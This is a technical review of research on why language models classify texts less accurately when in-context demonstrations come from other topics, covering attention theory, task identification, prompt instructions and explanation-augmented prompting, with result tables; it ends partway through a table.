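*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact error for a model with one attention layer. The inputs are drawn from K perpendicular vectors, called features, and the labels follow a new linear rule in each prompt. To answer a query, the model has to find earlier copies of the same feature and use their label.

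Two kinds of weight determine whether it succeeds. For a query v and a different feature v′, they are

α = vᵀQv and β = v′ᵀQv

where Q is the attention matrix that the model learned in training. A large α directs attention to the correct feature, and a large β directs it to a wrong one. The correct feature receives the share

exp(α) / (exp(α) + S)

where S is the sum of exp(β) over the wrong features. The expected error for that query is

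(S² + Σ exp(β)²) / (2K(exp(α) + S)²)

With four features, α = 5 and every β = 0, the correct feature gets 98% of the attention and the error is below 0.0001. If α is also 0, that feature's share falls to 25%, the same as guessing, and the error rises to 0.094.

Deng and colleagues trained the model on one set of features and tested it on another. If the test features are perpendicular to all the training features, α and β are both zero and the model can only guess. But the error does not depend only on distance from the training features, because the model can also fail on features from the same space, for example when the query points in the average direction of the training features.

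This theory covers cases where the demonstrations and the query shift together, away from the training data. In the genre experiments, the demonstrations and the query differ from each other and all the subjects are familiar to the model, so the theory does not describe travel demonstrations with a history test. The paper's tests on real text have a similar limitation. In one, a BERT classifier learned from training on pairs of sentences from fiction, not from a prompt. It made more errors on government documents, telephone conversations and magazine articles the less they resembled the fiction. Travel texts showed no clear trend.

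Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, come closer to the right comparison. In a toy regression task, they varied how strongly the query was correlated with the examples without changing the correlation among the examples. A correlated query lowered the error modestly with linear attention, a simplified form without the exponential, and much more with the softmax attention described above.

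Linear attention can handle a distant query because it effectively estimates one rule from all the examples and applies it to the query. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier theoretical work by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found linear attention robust when only the query changes. The harm from distance may therefore depend on the exponential weighting, which makes a model draw most heavily on the nearest examples.

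Letey and colleagues also show that correlated examples count as fewer. If the query is independent of them, ℓ examples are worth

ℓ × (1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the amount of noise in the labels and k₂ measures the correlation among the examples, starting from 1 for none. With no noise and k₂ = 2, forty examples are worth twenty. If something similar holds for text, five reviews of health books would teach a model less than five reviews on varied subjects. Ordinary off-topic demonstrations, which can cover many subjects, would then have an advantage over on-topic ones, and the measured gap would understate the harm from distance. Off-topic demonstrations on a single subject would make a fairer comparison.

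### Failing to identify the task

A model may already know how to recognise a review and need the demonstrations only to see that this is what the user wants. In 2021, Xie and colleagues described in-context learning as this kind of inference:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_t p(y | x, t) p(t | D)

The model's prediction combines the answers for each task t learned in training, weighted by how likely t is given the demonstrations D. If the demonstrations leave two tasks equally likely, the prediction is a mixture of both, no matter how well the model can do either task.

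Pan and colleagues (2023) call this task recognition and distinguish it from task learning, in which the model picks up a new link between texts and labels. Researchers test task learning by replacing labels such as "positive" and "negative" with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". The genre prompts use the labels Class 1 and Class 2, so they require both abilities. The model has to recognise that the classes are based on genre and learn which genre each label stands for. When ChatGPT found sensible criteria but swapped the two classes, it failed at task learning.

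Tong and colleagues give a bound on how fast demonstrations identify a known task. With N demonstrations, the difference between the model's probability for an answer and the probability under the right task is at most

βe^(−αN) + ε

for large enough N. In this formula, α is the evidence that each demonstration provides against the closest rival task, β covers influences that do not grow with N, such as how common the task was in training, and ε is the model's departure from ideal inference. (These are not the attention weights above.) If β is 1, five demonstrations bring the first term down to 0.08 when α is 0.5, but only to 0.61 when α is 0.1.

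One example of weak evidence is a prompt with "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", followed by "USA". Both pairs fit either "capital" or "largest city", so the answer could be Washington or New York. The pairs "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out "capital".

They also asked two Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. Some demonstrations used distinctive national sports, which point to one rule, and others used sports that fit several plausible rules. With eight demonstrations, the ambiguous ones gave much lower accuracy:

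| Model | Ambiguous demonstrations | Identifying demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 16.4% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 20.2% | 60.2% |

The larger model scored only about four points higher with either kind, so size did not make up for ambiguity. All the demonstrations were about countries and sports, so a model can lose about 40 points without any change of topic.

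A second experiment shows why adding demonstrations may not help. The 235-billion-parameter model had to add three-digit numbers after seeing up to 50 demonstrations that used the wrong symbol for addition. The model's probabilities for the correct digits stabilized as demonstrations were added if every demonstration used "×", but still fluctuated at high counts if the symbol varied between "×", "/" and "−".

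Neither experiment explains why off-topic demonstrations should identify a task less well. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* suggests a reason. In that paper, Wang and colleagues analyse a model trained on several regression tasks, each with its own typical inputs. After the model has seen the demonstrations, the relative weight of tasks a and b is

(π_a / π_b) × exp(Ψ_input + Ψ_error)

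where π_a and π_b are their weights before the demonstrations. Ψ_error is positive if task a fits the demonstrated labels better. Ψ_input is positive if the demonstrations look more like the inputs that went with task a in training. In one simulation, four tasks fitted the labels about equally well, and the task whose training inputs were closest to the demonstrations received the most weight.

Topic could therefore mislead a model even if it did not separate the classes. For example, a model that had often seen religious texts sorted by denomination might favour that task when all the demonstrations were about religion. The model would not be using a rule based on topic words, and balancing the topic across the classes would not solve the problem.

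A model that relies on a topic shortcut has also misidentified the task, because it takes the task to be sorting by subject. The two explanations differ when topic cannot separate the classes. If the model still sorts by formality or sentiment, it has misidentified the task for some other reason. Naming the classes "Review" and "News" would help in both cases, so that change alone could not show which explanation is right. It would be more useful to count how many of the wrong criteria ChatGPT wrote in the genre experiment referred to topic.

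### Limits set by training

Demonstrations cannot identify a task that the model cannot perform. The evidence for this limit comes mostly from small models trained on mathematical functions.

*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* compares a GPT-2 model trained only on linear functions with an ordinary linear regression fitted to the same demonstrations. On quadratic functions, the two made similar errors once they had enough examples. The GPT-2 model's error also peaked when the number of examples equalled the number of input dimensions, a known behavior of linear regression.

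*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* examines how varied training tasks must be for a model to generalize to new ones. Each task is a linear function, which corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space. The experimenters trained models on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested them on all directions. With training angles below about 120 degrees, the models did well only on directions near those they had trained on. Above that threshold, they did well on all directions, including those missing from their training. The threshold was the same for models with two, three and ten layers. However, the narrowly trained models beat standard regression on familiar tasks when examples were few.

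Kwon and colleagues prove a similar result for a model with one layer of linear attention. They draw the training tasks from a low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane within a larger space, and tilt the test tasks away from it by an angle θ. For tasks with r dimensions and label noise σ², the error approaches

r sin²θ + σ²

as the prompt grows without limit. With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 1.25 at 30 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees, where the model does no better than answering zero every time. No number of demonstrations removes this error. Training on tasks from two perpendicular subspaces does remove it for every angle in between, given long enough prompts, although the model never saw the intermediate tasks. Kwon and colleagues also prove that a small adjustment to the weights of the first model could have the same effect.

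If a limit set by training causes the loss, the loss should persist as demonstrations are added and disappear after suitable further training. Changing the demonstrations should remove a loss caused by a shortcut in the prompt.

GPT-4o classified 90.4% of the test texts correctly with on-topic demonstrations, so an inability to recognise the genres in these texts does not explain its loss of accuracy across domains. Its training could still limit how well it transfers a distinction from one subject to another, but the toy experiments on new tasks do not test that.

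### How far the toy models apply

The 120-degree threshold concerns new tasks with the same kind of inputs, whereas a move from travel to history changes the inputs and keeps the task the same. Kwon and colleagues find that changes to the inputs can increase error far more than changes to the task, but they change the inputs in the demonstrations and the query together. In their theory, the error grows without limit as the training data's coverage of the new inputs shrinks towards zero. Large models are trained on a lot of text about both travel and history, so we can infer little about them from this result.

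Wang and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on a task in which a random mathematical rule assigned words to ten labels. The model scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten pairs of words and labels and it only had to look up the answer. A GPT-2 model trained on the first task learned to do it, so this type of model can learn the task. However, the rule had no connection with the meaning of the words, which makes it very unlike genre.

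The toy results show that certain failures are possible and what would fix them, but not how many of the 21.6 points GPT-4o lost come from any of these failures. If the results apply to large models at all, they suggest that variety in training matters more than the number of layers. That would favour the large models of 2026, because developers train them on a wide range of text.

### Cues learned in training

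A misleading cue can also come from the model's training rather than from the demonstrations. GPT-4's 31-point drop on sentence pairs with added negative words, for example, occurred without any demonstrations. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* studies a less obvious cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence, which it defines as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" share this pattern, and a model may answer "France" to both.

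The researchers trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 sentences about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts, using either the usual pattern or one from another domain. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows results for the usual pattern with its key words replaced by words of opposite meaning.

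| OLMo 2 model | Usual pattern | Pattern from another domain | Drop | Usual pattern, opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93 | 42 | 51 | 90 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 51 | 41 | 90 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 40 | 54 | 93 |

Changing the pattern lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points, while reversing the meaning lowered it by at most three. The largest model had the largest drop. But putting random words in the usual pattern lowered accuracy to between 13% and 24%, so the models did not respond to grammar alone.

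The design probably encouraged the models to rely on the pattern during training. The sentences stated only that two things were associated, without saying whether the second was a country, an employer or a genre, so the pattern was one of the few clues to which fact each sentence required.

The evidence from models without this special training is weaker. GPT-4o scored 69% on classifying the sentiment of tweets with reworded "in-domain" instructions and 36% with reworded "cross-domain" ones. It scored 44% and 21% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. But the researchers counted an instruction as in-domain for a given text if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as cross-domain if it had not. Reworded versions of instructions that worked would probably do better than those of instructions that failed, whatever the reason for the failure. The paper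 calls its GPT-4o results speculative because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the model trained on these instructions.

None of these prompts contained demonstrations, so the results do not measure an out-of-domain gap. The genre experiments used the same test texts with on-topic and off-topic demonstrations, so a cue that GPT-4o learned in training would be present in both cases. Like a built-in preference for one label, it would tend to lower both scores. It could widen the gap only if on-topic demonstrations helped the model overcome the cue and off-topic ones did not. For instance, on-topic news items written in a chatty style could show the model that a chatty text is not necessarily a review.

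Running the test texts with a prompt that names the classes but gives no demonstrations would help to identify such cues. If the model makes the same errors as it does with off-topic demonstrations, the errors probably come from training. A shortcut learned from the prompt should produce errors that do not occur without demonstrations and that change when different demonstrations are drawn.

### What each cause predicts

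Existing results count against topic shortcuts as the only cause. GPT-4o lost accuracy on machine-written texts, where topic probably did not separate the classes. This could happen if the model gave more weight to demonstrations that resembled the test text, or if it failed to identify the task because the classes had no names. On genre, GPT-4o had almost stopped improving by the fifth off-topic demonstration per class. This could happen if later demonstrations did not contradict a topic shortcut, but also if all the demonstrations were equally distant from the test text or equally ambiguous.

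The table shows the expected result under each cause if an experimenter starts with off-topic demonstrations and changes one thing. The entries are inferences from the mechanisms, and none of the studies described here tested the first change directly. For the two causes that arise in training, the entries refer to errors on the test texts. Most of these errors should occur with either set of demonstrations.

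| Cause | Topic balanced across classes | More off-topic demonstrations | Classes named | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface shortcut based on topic | Gap mostly closes | Gap narrows if some of them break the topic rule | Gap narrows, because topic becomes an unlikely basis | No clear direction |
| Weighting by resemblance | Gap remains | Gap narrows only if some of them resemble the test text | Gap remains unless the model can answer from the names alone | Gap narrows if the model compares genre more than topic |
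| Failure to identify the task | Gap narrows if topic was the rival reading | Gap narrows if they rule out rival tasks | Gap mostly closes | Little change if the demonstrations are ambiguous |
| Limits set by training | Errors remain | Errors level off and remain | Errors remain | Errors fall only if training was also more varied |
| Cues learned in training | Errors remain | Errors fall if the demonstrations contradict the cue | Errors remain | Errors remain unless training weakened the cue |

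## Telling the model which features to use and which to ignore

If off-topic demonstrations lead a model to sort texts by topic, the simplest remedy is to tell it not to. Roussinov and colleagues tried this, keeping the demonstrations and test texts from before and changing only the instructions. The most detailed instructions raised accuracy for every model on both tasks, in one case by 20 points. But these instructions did more than tell the model to ignore topic, so the gains do not show what caused the loss.

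### Three prompts for each task

For genre, the basic prompt asks the model to list criteria that separate the classes and then apply them. The "simple control" version adds that the criteria should concern genre, or writing style, and not topic or length. This forbids a possible shortcut, but it also tells the model for the first time that the task is about genre. Telling the model to ignore length probably made no difference, because every text was a 1,000-character window.

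"Detailed control" keeps this wording and puts a list of features ahead of the demonstrations. It asks the model to consider:

- formality and tone
- structure, such as a continuous story or a set of questions and answers
- how complex or specialised the language is
- purpose, such as informing, reporting, instructing or starting a discussion
- sentence length, active voice, and first, second or third person
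- citations, personal experiences, step-by-step advice, and questions to the reader or a community

The prompt then repeats the ban on using topic and length, lists 19 subjects that the analysis must not mention, and requests criteria that would work for a text on any topic.

For machine-written text, simple control adds one sentence telling the model not to use topic. Detailed control repeats the ban more forcefully, extends it to length and names the same 19 subjects. It also tells the model to focus on how the texts are written rather than what they are about. It lists no features, although Roussinov and colleagues describe detailed control in general as specifying which features to prioritise.

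### Accuracy with each prompt

The table gives the percentage of test texts that each model classified correctly. The last column is the gain from detailed control divided by the original gap. For GPT-4o on genre, this is (76.0 − 68.8) / (90.4 − 68.8), or 33%.

| Task and model | On-topic, basic | Off-topic, basic | Off-topic, simple control | Off-topic, detailed control | Gain as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
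| **Genre** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 33% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 77.2 | 78.4 | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 23% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 14% |
| **Machine-written text** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 65.2 | 68.4 | 85.2 | 114% |
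| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 82.0 | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 67.2 | 66.0 | No gap |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 76.4 | 91% |

The abstract says the method reduces the gap by up to 20 percentage points, but that figure is GPT-4o's gain in off-topic accuracy on machine-written text. GPT-4o's gap on that task was 17.6 points, so it cannot have shrunk by 20.

On genre, the three strongest models gained between 6.4 and 7.2 points and the other three between 1.2 and 2.4. The standard error of each off-topic score is between 2.4 and 3.1 points even if the judgments are independent, so the smaller gains could easily be chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku's gain amounts to three texts out of 250, and a net change that small can never be significant under McNemar's test, which Roussinov and colleagues used for the gap but do not report for these gains. GPT-4o's net change of 18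 texts would be significant if the model was right under one prompt and wrong under the other on no more than 84 texts. That limit is somewhat too high, because ten judgments share each prompt and so may not be independent.

Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got most of their gain from simple control. Perhaps it was enough to tell them that the task was about genre, or that they should ignore topic. GPT-4o gained just 1.2 points from simple control and needed the longer prompt to improve much.

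### Which parts of the prompt mattered

To find out what made the detailed genre prompt work, Roussinov and colleagues removed parts of it and tested GPT-4o again.

| Prompt for GPT-4o, off-topic demonstrations | Accuracy | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full detailed control | 76.0 | 0% |
| Half of the genre features | 75.2 | 11% |
| No definition of topical features | 74.4 | 22% |
| No list of genre features | 72.8 | 44% |
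| Basic prompt | 68.8 | 100% |

They write that accuracy fell more than halfway to the baseline, but their figures show a loss of at most 44%. The three losses amount to two, four and eight texts, so their order is uncertain. If the order is right, the list of features to use contributed more than the definition of features to avoid.

The exact wording of each prompt made little difference. Three paraphrases of the detailed prompt scored between 75.6% and 76.4%, while paraphrases of the basic prompt scored between 67.6% and 68.4%.

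The number of demonstrations mattered more. With one per class, detailed control raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 59.2% to 59.6%. The gain grew to 2.6 points with two per class, 6.0 with three, 6.9 with four and 7.2 with five. This pattern is a little hard to reconcile with the surface-feature explanation. When each class has a single demonstration, the two texts will usually differ in topic, so telling the model to ignore topic should help most. With more texts per class, topic is less likely to separate the classes. However, ignoring topic helps only if the model can find a better rule in the demonstrations, and two texts may be too few for that.

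### From the remedy to the cause

The published results give on-topic accuracy only for the basic prompt, so a rise in accuracy after telling the model not to use topic is not enough to show that reliance on topic caused the loss.

| GPT-4o | On-topic demonstrations | Off-topic demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Genre, basic prompt | 90.4 | 68.8 |
| Genre, detailed control | Not reported | 76.0 |
| Machine-written text, basic prompt | 82.8 | 65.2 |
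| Machine-written text, detailed control | Not reported | 85.2 |

A better prompt can raise accuracy regardless of the demonstrations. If detailed control also raised GPT-4o's on-topic accuracy on genre by 7.2 points, to 97.6%, the gap would still be 21.6 points. If on-topic accuracy stayed at 90.4%, the gap would fall to 14.4 points.

For machine-written text, the gap between on-topic and off-topic accuracy must have narrowed somewhat, sampling error aside. Off-topic accuracy under detailed control was 85.2%, and on-topic accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap is at most 14.8 points, down from 17.6. But undoing the harm from off-topic demonstrations would only bring accuracy back to about 82.8%, the score GPT-4o reached with on-topic demonstrations and the basic prompt. The other 2.4 points may reflect a general improvement, although they amount to only six texts.

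Another reason to doubt that the ban on topic produced this 20-point gain is that topic probably did not separate the human texts from the machine-written ones. The gain may instead have come from the instruction to consider how the texts are written, since the basic prompt does not specify what kind of difference to look for.

For genre, the feature list gives the model information that Roussinov and colleagues wanted to withhold by leaving the classes undescribed. Several items nearly describe the sources of the texts. Step-by-step advice and questions to a community fit StackExchange, personal experiences fit the blog posts, and citations fit Wikipedia. A model could use these hints to guess which genres were involved even if it learned little from the demonstrations.

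Roussinov and colleagues also observed that accuracy tended to improve as the models' written answers relied less on topical criteria, especially in larger and newer models, but they give no figures. The detailed prompt tells the model not to mention subjects in its analysis, so a model that followed it would write fewer topical criteria whether or not topic still influenced its decisions. For machine-written text, the prompts asked only for answers, so there were no criteria to inspect. Roussinov and colleagues therefore seem right to be cautious about the mechanism.

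Filling the one empty cell for each task would show whether the gap narrowed. The quantity to calculate is

(off-topic gain from the prompt) − (on-topic gain from the prompt)

A positive value would mean that detailed control helps more when the demonstrations are off-topic, and zero would mean that it is a better prompt in general, helping equally in both cases. For GPT-4o on genre, with 250 texts per cell, the standard error would be about 4.8 points if the four scores were independent and on-topic accuracy stayed near 90%. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,400 texts per cell.

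A positive value could still come from the feature list instead of the ban. The experimenter should repeat the comparison with one prompt that only lists features and another that only forbids using topic, without mentioning genre or style.

### Feature lists help without a change of domain

Research on authorship suggests that giving the model a list of features can improve accuracy substantially even when there is no gap between domains. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to pick the author of a text from ten candidates. The table gives the model's micro F1 score, which here equals the percentage of correct answers.

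| Prompt | Blog posts | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 36.7 | 73.3 |
| Compare writing style, disregard topic | 36.7 | 73.3 |
| Compare grammar | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| Disregard topic and use a list of linguistic features | 86.7 | 90.0 |

Telling the model to ignore topic had no effect. Adding a list of features to use, including punctuation, modal verbs, humour and misspellings, raised the score on blog posts by 50 points. Each score seems to be based on only 30 texts, but a 50-point difference is unlikely to be chance. With 20 candidates, the list and the instruction to ignore topic together added 27.5 points on blog posts and 10 on emails. With ten candidates, the instruction alone raised the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on blog posts from 20.0 to 33.3, but the instruction and list together left its score on emails unchanged.

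An example from the same paper shows that a model can still rely on features it was told to ignore. GPT-4 had to decide whether the same person wrote two film reviews, and the prompt told it to disregard topic and content. It wrongly concluded that different people wrote them, saying that the styles were different and citing phrases such as "scary and atmospheric" from a review of a horror film. It had treated differences between the films as differences in style.

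*C-ReD* reports that descriptions of style similarly helped models detect machine-written Chinese. Models did much better when given a stylistic summary, written by the language model Qwen3, than when given only the question. These results make it more plausible that the genre list improved accuracy by supplying knowledge.

### Whether models follow such instructions

A model may keep using a feature after being told to ignore it, so a small gain from that instruction would not show that the feature was harmless. The two-rule tests by Si and colleagues can show which feature a model used. In one experiment, the usual task was to judge whether one text follows from another, but the instruction told text-davinci-002 to sort by a different feature. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed this feature.

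| Feature named in the instruction | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Source: government documents or fiction | 28.7 | 70.7 |
| Source: government documents or telephone calls | 39.5 | 80.8 |
| Negative words | 34.7 | 63.4 |
| Length | 27.3 | 34.1 |
| Word overlap | 39.2 | 35.4 |

The instruction changed the model's behaviour a lot when the feature was the source of the texts, but hardly at all when it was length or word overlap. For source, replacing 0 and 1 with meaningful label names worked even better, bringing the two figures to 95.5% and 97.7%. In the genre experiment, calling the classes "Review" and "News" might also do more than a long description of how to classify. On average, instructions barely affected Davinci, which had no extra training to follow them.

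These instructions told the model what to use. Warnings about what to ignore have given mixed results, even with models from 2026. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose the correct answer from a pair in which the wrong answer had been made to look better. When the wrong answer cited invented academic sources, a warning about such citations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma 4 26B. When the wrong answer had professional formatting, a similar warning lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points in all three models. Having the model review its first decision for bias raised accuracy in the formatting case by 0.8 to 4.4 points.

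The large gains should be interpreted with some caution because the invented citations always accompanied the wrong answer. A model that overreacted to the warning and rejected every answer with a citation would score very well. To detect this, the experimenter would have to put citations on some correct answers too.

Two other papers report instructions that failed. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt told two models not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal style when grading, but their grades were still biased. That result alone does not show whether the instruction reduced the bias. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) examined how the wording of a tool's description affected models' reports of how aversive a task was. Telling the models to treat the wording as cosmetic did not remove the effect in two of the four models.

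### When an instruction backfires

Telling a model to ignore information can also move its answers further from what they would be without that information. Christian and Mazor (2026) measured this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They asked two models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, in 520 prompts that varied the person's race and gender. They then removed race and gender from the same scenarios and asked again. The table gives the average distance between the two answers in log odds, where a distance of 1 means the odds of "yes" differ by a factor of about 2.7.

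| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the average preference for some groups over others, but every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. One reason is that instructions can shift all the answers in one direction. For example, both models became more likely to say "yes" when told to ignore race and gender. In a separate test with disputes between two people, telling GPT-4.1 not to favour the user turned its bias towards the user into a bias against them.

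Giving the models the answer from a copy that had not seen the information worked much better. Topic is harder to remove from a review than gender is from a loan application, but demonstrations that all share one topic would rule out a topic shortcut without relying on the model to follow an instruction.

Naming what the model should avoid may backfire. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reports that mentioning a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even if the prompt forbids it. In an example from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a model asked about the capital of France and told not to use the word "Paris" often writes it anyway. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that this effect grows when longer text follows the instruction.

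These studies measure whether a model writes a forbidden word, not whether it bases a classification on a forbidden feature, so the same problem may not affect the detailed genre prompt, which names 19 subjects and then presents ten demonstrations. GPT-4o also did slightly worse, not better, when Roussinov and colleagues removed the definition of topical features.

### Optimising prompts for unseen domains

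Roussinov and colleagues developed their prompts through preliminary experiments and tested them on a single collection. The feature list fits that collection's sources well, so it may help less with other genres, such as legal contracts or poems.

Automatic prompt search carries the same risk. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, found that prompts optimised on labelled texts from one group can lose accuracy when the texts change, as customer reviews often do. Their method adds unlabelled texts from the target group to the search. This improved accuracy on that group and left accuracy on the original group roughly unchanged, but the method requires knowing the target group in advance.

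Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, instead searches for the prompt with the best worst-case score:

max over prompts p of [ min over Q near P of the expected score of p on Q ]

P is the mix of texts in the evaluation data, and Q is any mix within a set distance of it. Suppose one prompt scores 90% on travel texts and 60% on history texts, while another scores 80% and 78%. If nine-tenths of the evaluation texts are about travel, the first prompt has the higher average, 87% to 79.8%. If up to half the texts in Q can be about history, the first prompt's worst case is 75% and the second's is 79%, so the method picks the second.

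Li reports a gain of about 25 points under domain shift on one task, automatic debugging, with no loss on tasks where accuracy was already stable. The method optimises zero-shot instructions, so this result does not show how well a prompt would counteract off-topic demonstrations. Also, with the usual measures of distance, Q can only change the proportions of texts already in the evaluation data. If that data has no history texts, the search cannot optimise a prompt for them.

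## Adding explanations to the examples

An explanation gives the reason for one demonstration's label, while an instruction specifies which features to use for every text. In the invented genre prompt, for example, the hotel review fits both the topic rule and the purpose rule, but adding "because the writer judges a hotel they stayed in" favours purpose. Suppose someone sorting by purpose would give a reason like this 80% of the time, and someone sorting by topic 5% of the time. The reason then multiplies the odds for purpose by 16, so odds of 3 to 1 for topic become about 5 to 1 for purpose.

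Two methods, X-ICL and X²-ICL, add model-written explanations to the examples. Both often raise accuracy on tests built to expose shortcuts. However, much of the gain seems to come from having the model reason before it answers rather than from the extra information in the examples.

### One reason, or one for every label

He, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed the version of X-ICL described here in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*. It starts with one human-written explanation per label. A language model reads these and explains the correct labels of eight other examples. The final prompt gives the text, explanation and label of all eight, and the model writes an explanation for the new text before labelling it.

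Honda and Oka introduced X²-ICL, in which each example gives a reason for every possible label, including the wrong ones, followed by the correct label. The model then gives a reason for every possible label for the new text and chooses the label with the most valid reasoning.

Honda and Oka describe both methods with one formula:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | r, x) p(r | x) dr

Here r is a reason, p(r | x) is the probability that the model generates that reason for text x, and p(y | r, x) is the probability of label y given both the reason and the text. The integral averages p(y | r, x) over all possible reasons, weighting each by its probability.

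Neither method calculates this sum. In X-ICL, the model writes a single reason r′ and picks the label with the highest p(y | r′, x). In X²-ICL, it writes a reason for each of the L labels and picks the label with the highest p(y | r₁, …, r_L, x).

One test example shows how X-ICL and X²-ICL differ. The first text says that David Carter, born in November 1953, played nine seasons in the National Football League. The second says that he played there until he was 52. The correct label is "contradiction". With X-ICL, GPT-4o reasoned that the first text doesn't give the years he played, and answered "neutral". With X²-ICL, it also had to argue for a contradiction. It calculated that he would have been playing in 2005, judged this unlikely after a nine-season career, and chose the correct label.

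Suppose the model would give the "no dates" reason 70% of the time and the arithmetic 30%, and that the probability of "contradiction" is 5% after the first reason and 95% after the second. The full sum then gives "contradiction" a probability of only 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 32%. X²-ICL can still reach the right answer because the model compares the two arguments directly, even if it would rarely generate the better one.

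The comparison can also lead to a wrong answer. In another example, the first text says that a racing driver currently competes in a series, and the second says that he "used to" compete in it. X-ICL gave the correct answer, "contradiction". With X²-ICL, GPT-4o chose "entailment" (the second text follows from the first), based on the argument that someone who competes now must also have competed before.

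### Which explanations help

He et al. tested X-ICL on five models with eight demonstrations. The table shows average accuracy on a mix of sentence-pair tests, most of them adversarial.

| Model | No explanations | Human-written | ChatGPT, without human examples | ChatGPT, with human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
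| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 48.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 69.7 |

Only the explanations that ChatGPT wrote after seeing human examples helped every model. Human-written explanations lowered the average for three of the five models. He et al. found that models given human explanations tended to copy the test sentences instead of analysing them. ChatGPT's explanations were long when it had no human examples to follow, and asking for shorter ones raised Mistral's average from 46.4% to 56.2%. The style of the explanations therefore matters a lot, probably because the model imitates it when writing its own.

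The content of the explanations also matters. When the researchers swapped explanations between demonstrations, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse than with no explanations at all. This shows that mismatched explanations hurt performance, but not that correct ones help the model find the right rule. The mismatched explanations may simply have taught the model to write something irrelevant before answering.

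A gain on adversarial tests also does not always mean that a model has become more robust, because it may have improved about as much on ordinary tests. X-ICL added 7.1 points for Zephyr on SNLI, the ordinary dataset that supplied most of the demonstrations, and 6.5 points on the adversarial inference sets. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 3.6 points on SNLI and 8.4 points on the adversarial sets.

### Results for X²-ICL

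Honda and Oka tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Phi-4 and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations for all five models. The researchers ran each test with four random seeds, which changed the demonstrations and test items, and used up to 500 items per set. The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy.

| Test set | Source of demonstrations | Plain | X-ICL | X²-ICL |
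|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary) | SNLI | 91.0 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| HANS (overlapping words) | SNLI | 88.1 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| NaN (negation) | SNLI | 76.0 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| PISP (misleading patterns in the second sentence) | SNLI | 77.9 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| ST (stress tests) | SNLI | 78.3 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 1 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 77.4 |
| ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 1 | 61.1 | 63.9 | 67.6 |
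| ANLI round 3 | ANLI round 1 | 61.6 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| QQP (ordinary) | QQP | 83.7 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| PAWS (overlapping words) | QQP | 65.2 | 63.8 | 70.9 |

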